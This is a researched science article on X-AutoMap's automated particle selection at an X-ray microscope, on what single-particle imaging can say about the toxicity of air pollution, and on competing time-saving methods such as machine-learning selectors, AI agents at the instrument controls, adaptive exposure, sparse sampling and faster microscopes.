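Iron in different forms can exchange electrons, and some of these reactions could harm cells. Metallic or partly oxidised iron can pass electrons to oxygen, producing hydrogen peroxide. Iron that has lost two electrons then reacts with the peroxide:

$$\mathrm{Fe^{2+} + H_2O_2 \rightarrow Fe^{3+} + OH^- + {}^{\bullet}OH}.$$

The last product is the hydroxyl radical, which attacks fats, proteins and DNA. Copper and some carbon compounds can take part in similar exchanges and may return the iron to a form that can react again. A particle that brings these materials to the same place in the lung might therefore do more harm than the same amounts inhaled separately. O'Day and colleagues expect mixtures of oxidised and less oxidised iron to have a disproportionate effect on cells. They inferred this mechanism from the particles' chemistry, and X-AutoMap's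 images of iron, calcium and silicon cannot show whether it occurs.

Neighbouring materials also matter because they can affect how much iron dissolves, and dissolved iron can react more readily in the fluid lining the lungs. Zhang (2021), in *Abundance and Fractional Solubility of Aerosol Iron During Winter*, found that on average only 1.3% of the iron in fine particles was soluble. The soluble share fell on dusty days, although there was more iron in the air, and rose on hazy days. Acid in the particles greatly increased solubility. Calcium carbonate neutralises acid, so iron mixed with limestone dust might stay less soluble than iron next to an acidic sulphate. Whether grains are mixed or separate might therefore matter in practice, but a researcher would need to know that the calcium was in a carbonate.

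Some iron-bearing particles may also travel beyond the lungs. *PM2.5 Induce Endothelial‐Mesenchymal Transition and Cardiac Fibrosis via the NCOA4‐Mediated Ferritinophagy* reports on mice that inhaled PM2.5 for 90 days. Iron-bearing particles were the most numerous metal-bearing particles in their blood serum and had increased the most relative to unexposed mice. The paper concludes that iron-bearing particles were more likely than others to enter the bloodstream. The comparison with unexposed mice helps because blood normally contains iron. However, if the mice inhaled more iron-bearing particles than other kinds, the larger increase would not show that each one entered the blood more easily. The counts also do not show whether the arrangement of elements inside a particle made any difference.

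### The figure of 7 million deaths

In its announcement, Brookhaven National Laboratory links fine particles in air pollution to an estimated 7 million premature deaths a year. The number is reasonable if it includes smoke from household stoves and fires, but too high for outdoor fine particles alone.

The Health Effects Institute (2025), a Boston research organisation that publishes the State of Global Air reports, attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution. It attributes 4.9 million to outdoor PM2.5, 2.8 million to household air pollution and 470,000 to ozone. The three figures add up to slightly more than the total, probably because some people were exposed to more than one kind of pollution.

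The laboratory's figure of 7 million deaths probably comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), which has long used about that number for outdoor and household pollution together. The WHO's estimate for outdoor pollution alone is 4.2 million a year, the figure cited in Inside Climate News' *Climate-Fueled Wildfires and Dust Storms Drove Up Air Pollution Around the World*. The laboratory's figure is 67% higher than that and 43% higher than the institute's estimate for outdoor particles. The sentence in the announcement is defensible because household smoke also contains fine particles. But the X-AutoMap team studied city air, and readers may well assume the 7 million refers to that.

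The estimates are still changing. WHO's *Together for health, we stand with science* (2026) announced that new data on deaths from air pollution would come out on 30 June 2026. In November, Euronews' *Countries failing air quality targets could save 9 million lives* (2026) gave a considerably higher figure, but for the lives countries could save each year by meeting their targets.

Such numbers vary because researchers calculate them from statistical risks. If $B$ people in a population die of a disease, and exposure multiplies the risk of dying from it by $R$, the number of deaths attributed to the exposure is

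$$D = B\,\frac{R-1}{R}.$$

If the risk is 1.25 times as high as in clean air, for example, pollution accounts for a fifth of the deaths. The value of $R$ comes largely from studies that follow many people and compare death rates at different concentrations of PM2.5. The usual global estimates assume that a microgram of sea salt carries the same risk as a microgram of brake dust, so they cannot show which particles are responsible for the deaths. The 7 million figure is therefore a reason to study air pollution, but it is little evidence of the value of examining single particles.

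### Composition or total mass

Many researchers doubt that all particles are equally harmful. In the Los Angeles paper, Pattammattel and colleagues note that particle mass has often correlated poorly with rates of illness and death. They take this as a sign that a particle's physical and chemical make-up strongly influences how harmful it is. They also cite experiments in which iron particles made for research caused inflammation and damaged cells and DNA.

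In the San Joaquin Valley, the farming region around Fresno, O'Day and colleagues found four to nine times as much PM2.5 in winter as in summer, mainly because of ammonium nitrate, a salt that forms in the air. Many toxicologists suspect that this salt does less harm than the same weight of soot or metal. If they are right, the danger differs less between the seasons than the total mass does, and a policy that removed only the nitrate would save fewer lives than expected from the drop in mass.

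Much more evidence from human studies supports the case for mass. The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded in its 2019 scientific assessment that PM2.5 causes cardiovascular disease and early death. It found no single component or source more consistently related to health effects than total mass. O'Day and colleagues write that causal links between particle pollution and health outcomes are lacking. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's conclusion, unless they mean how particles cause harm inside the body, which is less well understood.

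Laboratory results with metals do not settle whether the amounts people breathe affect health, partly because researchers often use higher doses. Pattammattel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established a clear relationship between the total concentration of iron and health effects. Iron may have little effect at ordinary levels, or only certain forms of it may affect health, and measurements of total iron obscure their effect.

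Studies of large populations have trouble separating the health effects of different particle components. Soot, metals and nitrate can all build up together on a still winter day, so a city with more of one often has more of the others. Monitoring stations also measure particle mass in far more places than detailed composition. The failure to identify a clearly more harmful component is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that all components are equally harmful.

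Some researchers measure oxidative potential as a compromise. They mix particles with an antioxidant or a similar chemical and measure how quickly the particles use it up. The test captures the combined effect of metals and organic compounds without identifying them all, and it relates more directly to the proposed mechanism than mass does. But different versions of the test respond to different components, and it is not yet clear that any predicts illness better than mass.

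Regulators set their limits by mass. The WHO recommends an annual average of no more than 5 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre of air, and its least strict interim target is 35. According to the Global Alliance against Chronic Respiratory Diseases' *State of Global Air 2025 report* (2025), 36% of people live with PM2.5 levels above even that target. Not yet knowing which component is most toxic is a poor reason to delay reducing their exposure. Relaxing the limits for components that seem harmless would also be risky while the evidence is so incomplete.

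Composition could still help governments decide which sources to tackle first. O'Day and colleagues expect brakes and other non-exhaust sources to make up a growing share of urban particles as exhaust gets cleaner. Under a mass limit, cutting brake wear counts the same as cutting an equal mass from any other source. Evidence that brake particles are more harmful would be a reason to cut them first, but it would have to come from studies of health as well as chemistry.

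### From images to toxicity

The X-AutoMap demonstration measured neither toxicity nor exposure. None of the images shows that a mixed particle is more harmful than a side-by-side one.

The amount of material was also tiny compared with what people breathe. Five hundred particles, each 1 micrometre wide and about as dense as rock, would weigh 0.65 billionths of a gram. Someone who breathes 15 cubic metres of air a day, with 10 micrograms of PM2.5 in each cubic metre, inhales about 230,000 times that mass daily. To estimate exposure, researchers would need to know how much of each kind of particle is in the air, how long people breathe it and how much stays in their lungs.

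Testing toxicity requires living cells, animals or people. The Stockholm researchers took a mobile exposure system to the subway platform, where the particles could settle from the air onto cells. They also tested particles suspended in liquid. Exposing cells directly to the air avoids the changes that collecting particles and putting them in liquid can cause.

HXN can help with such experiments by showing where particles end up. In the 2022 study, Pattammattel and colleagues exposed macrophages, immune cells that engulf foreign material, to iron-coated carbon nanoparticles for six hours. They then dried the cells and used the microscope to find the nanoparticles and study their chemistry. X-AutoMap might speed up this kind of search, especially if researchers had hundreds of cells to examine. They would still need a separate measurement, such as the number of dead cells or the amount of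 inflammatory signals released, to find out whether the particles harmed the cells.

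## Other ways to save time at the X-ray microscope

X-AutoMap saves beam time by leaving most of a sample out of the detailed scan. Other groups have tried models trained to select where to scan, AI agents that run the instrument, uneven or sparse scans, and faster microscopes. Their results are hard to compare directly with X-AutoMap's drop from 44 hours to 10, because some of these methods reduce the number of points measured, some reduce the time spent on each point, and some mainly reduce the time people spend deciding what to do next.

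### Models that choose where to look

In 2022, researchers at Argonne published ROI-Finder, an early machine-learning program for choosing areas in XRF maps. They tested it on *E. coli* bacteria, some healthy and some poisoned. The program found the cells in a map, described each by a short list of features and grouped similar cells together, so nobody had to label examples beforehand. It then recommended cells for detailed scans. Grouping works well when a sample contains many objects of a few kinds. An air filter holds many more kinds of particle, and a single unusual particle doesn't form a group.

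FAST, developed at Argonne National Laboratory in 2023, chooses individual points to measure instead of whole areas, focusing on places where the signal changes. In a test on a thin layer of tungsten diselenide, it found every tiny bubble trapped under the material after scanning 20% of the sample, according to Argonne. This took 40 minutes instead of 200. The fivefold speed-up is close to X-AutoMap's 4.4-fold one, and it also comes almost entirely from measuring fewer points.

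FAST's developers trained it on an ordinary photograph rather than X-ray images. One of them, Zichao Di, told Argonne National Laboratory that this was one of the surprising things about it. A photograph is probably enough because edges look much the same in any image. But steel particles and grains of soil both stand out from the filter, so a program that looks for edges wouldn't single out the steel, as a rule about elements could.

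SYNAPS-I is the most direct comparison, because its first demonstration at NSLS-II used the same microscope as X-AutoMap. It is a collaboration of five US national laboratories, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, that brings machine learning into X-ray and neutron experiments. The project aims to train a model with a billion adjustable parameters on data from more than 100 beamlines, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. Training on data from many kinds of sample could reduce the need to train a new model for each experiment.

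In the demonstration at HXN, the system analysed images as they came in, identified interesting parts of a complex sample and sent the microscope back to scan them in detail. Daniel Allan, who leads NSLS-II's data engineering group, told Brookhaven National Laboratory that "conventional methods cannot perform this task effectively and reliably". Three weeks earlier, the laboratory had announced X-AutoMap, which does a similar job on the same instrument with conventional image processing.

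The two announcements don't necessarily contradict each other. Particles on a filter are mostly bright spots on a dark background, which a blob detector handles fairly well. On a microchip, one of the main samples SYNAPS-I is meant for, metal lines may fill the whole image, and the interesting part might be a small break in one of them. A brightness cut-off would find the lines but not the break. Allan's statement is therefore more convincing for chips than for air particles. Running both programs on the same survey of a filter would show whether the trained model finds any features that X-AutoMap misses.

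A trained model may also be harder to check than a written rule. It may miss types of particles that were rare in its training data, and retraining it between two experiments could change what it selects in the second.

### Looking for what no rule anticipated

Rules and most trained models are meant to detect things that people have specified, in words or through examples. Novelty-seeking algorithms, which researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee described in 2026, prioritize measurements unlike those already made. They could help X-AutoMap find combinations of elements that its user hasn't thought of, which it can't do now.

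A simple version for air particles would describe each candidate in the survey by a list $x$ of its element signals, and compare it with the lists $x_j$ of the particles already scanned. Its novelty would be the distance to the most similar of them,

$$n(x) = \min_j \lVert x - x_j \rVert.$$

After 50 scans of particles with iron and calcium, another such particle would score close to zero. A particle of copper and chromium would score high and go to the front of the queue, without anyone writing a rule for it. Once the microscope had scanned a few of these, others like them would lose priority too.

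The main difficulty is noise. Suppose an ordinary particle emits equal numbers of iron and calcium photons, and the survey detects only four. One time in eight, all four will come from the same element, and the particle will look like pure iron or pure calcium. A faulty detector reading could score higher than any real particle. The program would need to account for the uncertainty of each signal, or it would spend much of its time on faint particles that only appear unusual.

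Novelty search also produces a deliberately unrepresentative sample. If the microscope scans 20 strange particles and 20 common ones, half the images show strange particles, even if these make up only 1% of those on the filter. This is fine for finding unknown kinds of particle, but the images can't be used to estimate how common each kind is. For an air sample, it might be sensible to let a rule direct most of the run and reserve an hour or so for particles the rule would have skipped.

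### AI agents at the controls

An AI agent built on a language model can take over more of the operator's work by turning requests in plain English into instrument commands, analyzing the resulting images and choosing the next step. This mainly saves expert attention, and saves beam time only if the agent decides faster than a person or chooses better places to scan.

Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, tested agents at the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe of Argonne's Advanced Photon Source, which shares its name with the Brookhaven instrument. One agent wrote the commands, another checked them, a third interpreted images, and an administrator agent ran the code and interacted with the user.

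The researchers gave the agent three tasks. In the easiest, the user asked for a scan of a 100-micrometre square in 1-micrometre steps, at 10 milliseconds per point, and the agent had to work out the start and end positions. In the next, it had to find a single particle in an image and move the beam there. In the hardest, it had to compare two images of the same area. One showed bright spots where particles diffracted the beam, and the other showed fluorescence, with clumps of particles as broad bright patches. The agent had to choose a diffraction spot well away from the clumps and read its coordinates off the axes.

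Only OpenAI's o3 model did the image tasks reliably. GPT-4o and its smaller version had trouble reading the axes and matching positions between the two images. Each model had four attempts per task, which is too few to measure reliability well, since even four successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 50%. Much stronger models have since replaced all the tested models, so these failures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

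For the "learning on the job" in the paper's title, the system saved people's useful explanations in a database and retrieved them later for similar tasks, without retraining the models. Vriza and colleagues found that this improved the commands the agents wrote but did little for their reading of images. An agent could learn to call the right function but still send the beam to the wrong place because it had misread an axis.

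Argonne tried a more ambitious agent in 2026 as part of SYNAPS-I. It announced the trial on 5 October, describing a platform that scientists direct through chat. The agent had to find the boundary between two regions of a semiconductor chip from live images. These are hard to produce with ptychography because a computer must reconstruct each image from many overlapping measurements.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the team used a model called PtychoFM to reconstruct images quickly enough to guide the experiment as it ran. Meta's Segment Anything Model 3, which outlines objects in pictures, then marked the features in each image, and the agent used these to decide where to move next. The platform can make routine adjustments alone and ask for help when the risk or uncertainty is higher. The trial involved a single chip, and Argonne published neither a success rate for other chips nor a comparison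 with an experienced operator. The trial therefore shows that an agent can find such a boundary, but not whether it saves beam time.

For air particles, an agent would probably be more useful running X-AutoMap than replacing it. Choosing 500 particles one at a time would require 500 separate judgements, each of which could go wrong in a different way. An agent could instead write the rule for selecting particles, inspect the first few detailed scans and change the settings if the supposed calcium turned out to be potassium. Other researchers could still read the rule, provided that the system recorded each change and when the agent made it.

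### Spending longer on some points than others

After a quick survey, X-AutoMap scans only selected areas in detail. A less drastic option is to measure every point but spend longer on the promising ones. *Adaptive X-ray imaging with reinforcement learning* describes a test of this method at the Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource in California.

The researchers divided each scan into three passes. The first spent 5 milliseconds on every point. The second and third averaged 5 and 15 milliseconds per point, but before each one a small neural network used the data collected so far to distribute the time, giving each point between 3 and 998 milliseconds. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which it ran simulated scans and received a score for each, based on how accurately the final image reproduced the bright parts of the sample. The simulated samples were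 random bright rectangles on a dark background, so the team didn't have to collect or label any real images for training.

Longer exposure helps because of the randomness of photon counts. If a point emits detectable photons at an average rate $\lambda$ and the beam stays there for a time $t$, the measured rate has a variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\lambda}) = \frac{\lambda}{t}.$$

Ten times the exposure reduces the variance to a tenth. When only the bright parts count towards the score, taking the extra time from empty background does little harm.

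In simulations with a moderate or strong signal, the adaptive scan's mean squared error was about 33 to 43 times lower than that of an even scan of the same duration. With a very weak signal, it was only 1.8 times lower, because the first pass gave the network little information. On a real image of gold particles, the same networks achieved errors 30 to 33 times lower, although the scanning was still simulated.

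The gain at the beamline was much smaller. The team scanned gold particles 50 micrometres wide on plastic filters and weakened the beam with metal foils to make the task harder. Most points registered zero to three photons in the first 5-millisecond pass. The network still found the particles and gave them a median of 602 milliseconds per point in the last pass, 40 times as long as in the even scan. Yet the median error was only 2.5 times lower, at 0.33 compared with 0.81 for the even scan. If random photon counts had been the only source of error, that much extra exposure should have reduced it more than twentyfold.

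The paper attributes this mainly to the equipment. The motor could not change speed fast enough to give neighbouring points very different exposures, so the software had to alter some of the planned dwell times. Small errors in position could also shift an image by up to a full point, or 35 micrometres, which is most of the width of a particle. The reference image may also have contributed. The team measured it at 200 milliseconds per point, less time than the adaptive scan spent on the particles, so unless the beam was stronger for the reference, its noise would have counted as error in the other images.

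These results don't transfer easily to X-AutoMap's sample. Scanning the 200-micrometre square in 50-nanometre steps covers 16 million points. Three passes at the Stanford minimum of 3 milliseconds would take 40 hours, leaving only 4 of the 44 hours to redistribute. The Stanford team expects new detector electronics to shorten the minimum at least tenfold, which would cut the three passes to 4 hours or less. Adaptive exposure would then be attractive for air samples, because a particle that looked unpromising at first would still appear in the final image, if only faintly.

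### Measuring a fraction and calculating the rest

Sparse sampling measures only some points and uses a computer to estimate the rest. It works only if the measured points predict the missing ones well.

*Optimizing Paths for Adaptive Fly-Scan Microscopy* (Lu, Lynn and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for fly scans. The program starts with a rough path through 30 random points and estimates the rest of the image by averaging nearby measurements, giving closer ones more weight. It then picks several hundred new points, favouring places where the image changes steeply or measurements are sparse, and joins them into a short path. The microscope scans this path, and the cycle repeats.

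On a test image of simple shapes, the program measured 21% of the points, and its mean squared error was about a seventh of what it was when the program picked the new points at random. Lu and colleagues report that the method can cut scan time to about a third. They tested it on four stored images, including a standard photograph of a cameraman, and simulated a sample moving at 1 nanometre a second. X-AutoMap's detailed scans move 5,000 times as fast, and at that speed the motors would find it much harder to follow a path full of sharp turns.

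Small, scattered particles are a more basic problem. Suppose a program begins by measuring 1% of the 16 million points at random, as many as there are in X-AutoMap's survey. A round particle 1 micrometre wide covers about 314 points, and the chance of missing them all is

$$0.99^{314} \approx 4\%.$$

A particle 200 nanometres wide covers only about 13 points, so the program would miss it 88% of the time. The nearby measurements would all show empty filter, so the program would fill the gap with the same. With the same number of points, X-AutoMap's survey would miss such a particle less often, about 57% of the time with a beam 15 nanometres wide, because it sweeps the beam along continuous lines.

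Sparse sampling works much better when researchers scan the same area at many beam energies to identify compounds. *Reducing acquisition time and radiation damage* reports that 4 to 6% of the measurements can be enough. These scans contain a great deal of repetition. If a sample consists of $S$ compounds, the absorption at a point $p$ and energy $E$ is

$$D(p,E) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} t_s(p)\,\mu_s(E),$$

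where $\mu_s(E)$ is the spectrum of compound $s$ and $t_s(p)$ its thickness at that point. With two compounds of known spectra, two suitably chosen energies are enough to work out how much of each is present, and the absorption at every other energy follows from that.

The spectra needn't be known beforehand. For a particle with $S$ compounds, the microscope can map every point at $S$ energies and measure the full spectrum at $S$ points. If there is no noise and the chosen energies and points differ enough, a computer can calculate the rest exactly. For $N$ points and $n_E$ energies, this takes about $S(N+n_E)$ measurements instead of $N n_E$. The four-material particle that Pattammattel and colleagues mapped at HXN had 25,600 points and 73 energies, or nearly 1.9 million measurements. In principle, this method would need about 103,000, or 5.5% as many, and would shorten the 24-hour scan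 to about 80 minutes.

Real data are noisy, so a scan needs some extra measurements. Fly scanning also makes it impractical to pick single points, so the microscope has to measure whole rows. The paper's main improvement is to choose the rows that carry the most information. In one dataset, this recovered about 90% of the information, by the paper's own metric, from 4% of the measurements. An earlier method that chose rows at random needed 10 to 20%.

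X-AutoMap scans at a single beam energy, so it has no stack of similar maps to draw on, and skipping a point loses the data for every element there. However, the two methods could work well one after the other. Identifying the iron compounds in 500 particles at all 73 energies would take more than 420 hours at the speed of the earlier HXN experiment. If X-AutoMap found the particles and each contained no more than four iron compounds, the same calculation gives about 25 hours, before any allowance for noise. However, a rare compound might occur only in rows that the microscope did not measure at every energy, and the computer would then fit its signal as a mixture of the compounds already found.

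### A faster microscope

A faster microscope can save time without skipping any points. NSLS-II has built one that records 1,250 points a second. It could measure all 16 million points in X-AutoMap's square in about 3.6 hours, compared with 10 hours for X-AutoMap's partial scan. The U.S. Department of Energy describes the new instrument as about 20 times faster than current NSLS-II microscopes, but it would be 12.5 times faster than X-AutoMap's detailed scans, which already record 100 points a second.

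*A versatile high-speed x-ray microscope for sub-10 nm imaging* describes the instrument, RASMI, installed at the HXN beamline and designed for 3D imaging. It tracks the moving sample with an interferometer and can use either zone plates or multilayer Laue lenses. The detector currently limits the instrument's speed. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a faster detector and more X-rays could raise the rate to 10,000 points a second or more, which would cut the scan of the square to 27 minutes.

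Scanning faster collects fewer fluorescence photons from each spot. A spot that yields 100 iron photons in 10 milliseconds yields about eight in 0.8 milliseconds, and the random variation in the count rises from 10% to 35%. At 10,000 points a second, it would yield one photon on average, and more than a third of such spots would register none. A brighter beam or detectors that catch a larger share of the emitted X-rays could make up for this.

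The count rates that Masteghin and colleagues measured for gallium allow a rough estimate of what a faster scan would miss. If a point needs four photons to stand out from an almost empty background, a scan at 10 milliseconds per point could detect a layer of iron oxide about 18 nanometres thick. At 0.8 milliseconds, the layer would have to be about 230 nanometres thick. Adding up neighbouring points would recover the photons but lose the extra detail. The fast scan collects as many photons per unit area as a 10-millisecond scan with steps of about 177 nanometres, and both would take 3.6 hours.

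RASMI's published test results probably come from ptychography rather than fluorescence, because the instrument resolved details of about 6 nanometres in two dimensions on a microelectronics sample, much finer than the beam spots of 12 to 17 nanometres that Masteghin and colleagues measured at HXN. Ptychography uses X-rays that pass through the sample to a detector behind it, and these usually far outnumber fluorescence photons. A scan rate that is practical for ptychography may therefore be much too fast for finding calcium in a small particle.

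Beam vibration is a bigger problem in fast scans. If the beam shakes 100 times a second, each 10-millisecond measurement averages over a full cycle and is slightly blurred. A 0.8-millisecond measurement covers only part of the cycle, so neighbouring points shift in different directions and straight edges look jagged. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Faster X-ray Imaging Requires Improved Beam Stability* describes a new system at HXN that reduces these vibrations by correcting the electron beam that produces the X-rays. The existing mechanical system works well only for slow movements.

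### When choosing areas still pays

The table compares several ways of scanning the 200-micrometre square in 50-nanometre steps. The last column shows the average number of photons each scan would collect from a spot that yields 100 in 10 milliseconds. The times leave out pauses, and those for the two targeted scans include the survey.

| Scan | Dwell time per detailed point | Measuring time | Photons |
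|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square, X-AutoMap's settings | 10 ms | 44 hours | 100 |
| X-AutoMap's areas only (22%) | 10 ms | 10 hours | 100 |
| Whole square in the same 10 hours | 2.25 ms | 10 hours | 22 |
| Whole square, 1,250 points a second | 0.8 ms | 3.6 hours | 8 |
| X-AutoMap's areas, 1,250 points a second | 0.8 ms | 49 minutes | 8 |

If eight photons are enough, a fast scan of the whole square is probably the best option. It takes about a third as long as X-AutoMap's run and doesn't depend on a rule for choosing areas. It would also show many of the particles that X-AutoMap misses, though not the faintest ones. If 100 photons are needed, scanning faster doesn't help without more X-rays, and choosing areas saves as much time as before.

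Choosing areas on the fast microscope would save less time than the table shows. X-AutoMap can take up to a minute to start the detailed scans after each survey. Over 64 tiles, that could add 64 minutes to the 49 minutes of measuring, reducing the speed-up from 4.4 to 1.9. At 10,000 points a second, the pauses would take longer than scanning the whole square. The team could avoid most of these pauses by surveying all the tiles first, or by processing one tile while the microscope surveys the next.

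Targeting is still useful for measurements that are slow even on a fast instrument. Scanning the whole square from 60 angles to make a 3D image would take almost nine days at 1,250 points a second. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that RASMI can produce a full 3D image in about an hour, but an hour at that speed allows only 4.5 million points. With 60 angles, that covers an area about 14 micrometres on a side in 50-nanometre steps. A researcher who wanted to know whether an iron grain lay inside a calcium particle or on top of it would have to choose a few particles first.

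Radiation damage is another reason to scan selectively. X-rays can break chemical bonds and change an element's chemical state, and the U.S. Department of Energy is particularly concerned about this damage in large, delicate samples such as microchips. At X-AutoMap's settings, each square micrometre receives an average of 20 milliseconds of beam during the survey and 4 seconds during a detailed scan. Areas the program skips receive about a two-hundredth of the exposure that scanned areas do, and are much better preserved for later experiments.

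The selected particles don't get this protection, since they receive the full dose of the detailed scan plus a little from the survey. Adaptive exposure can increase their dose further, because it moves time from the empty background to the particles. A faster scan with the same beam reduces the dose, but it reduces the number of fluorescence photons in proportion. Using a brighter beam to recover those photons also brings back the damage. Detectors that catch more fluorescence would improve the image without adding to the dose.

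Sparse sampling over many energies reduces the total radiation dose, but unevenly. In one of the two schemes in *Reducing acquisition time and radiation damage*, the microscope measures a few rows at every energy, so those rows receive as high a dose as in a full scan. If the beam changes the iron there, the computer will use the altered spectra to fill in the rest of the map. For a fragile particle, it may be better to skip the detailed elemental scan and go straight from the survey to the chemical measurement.
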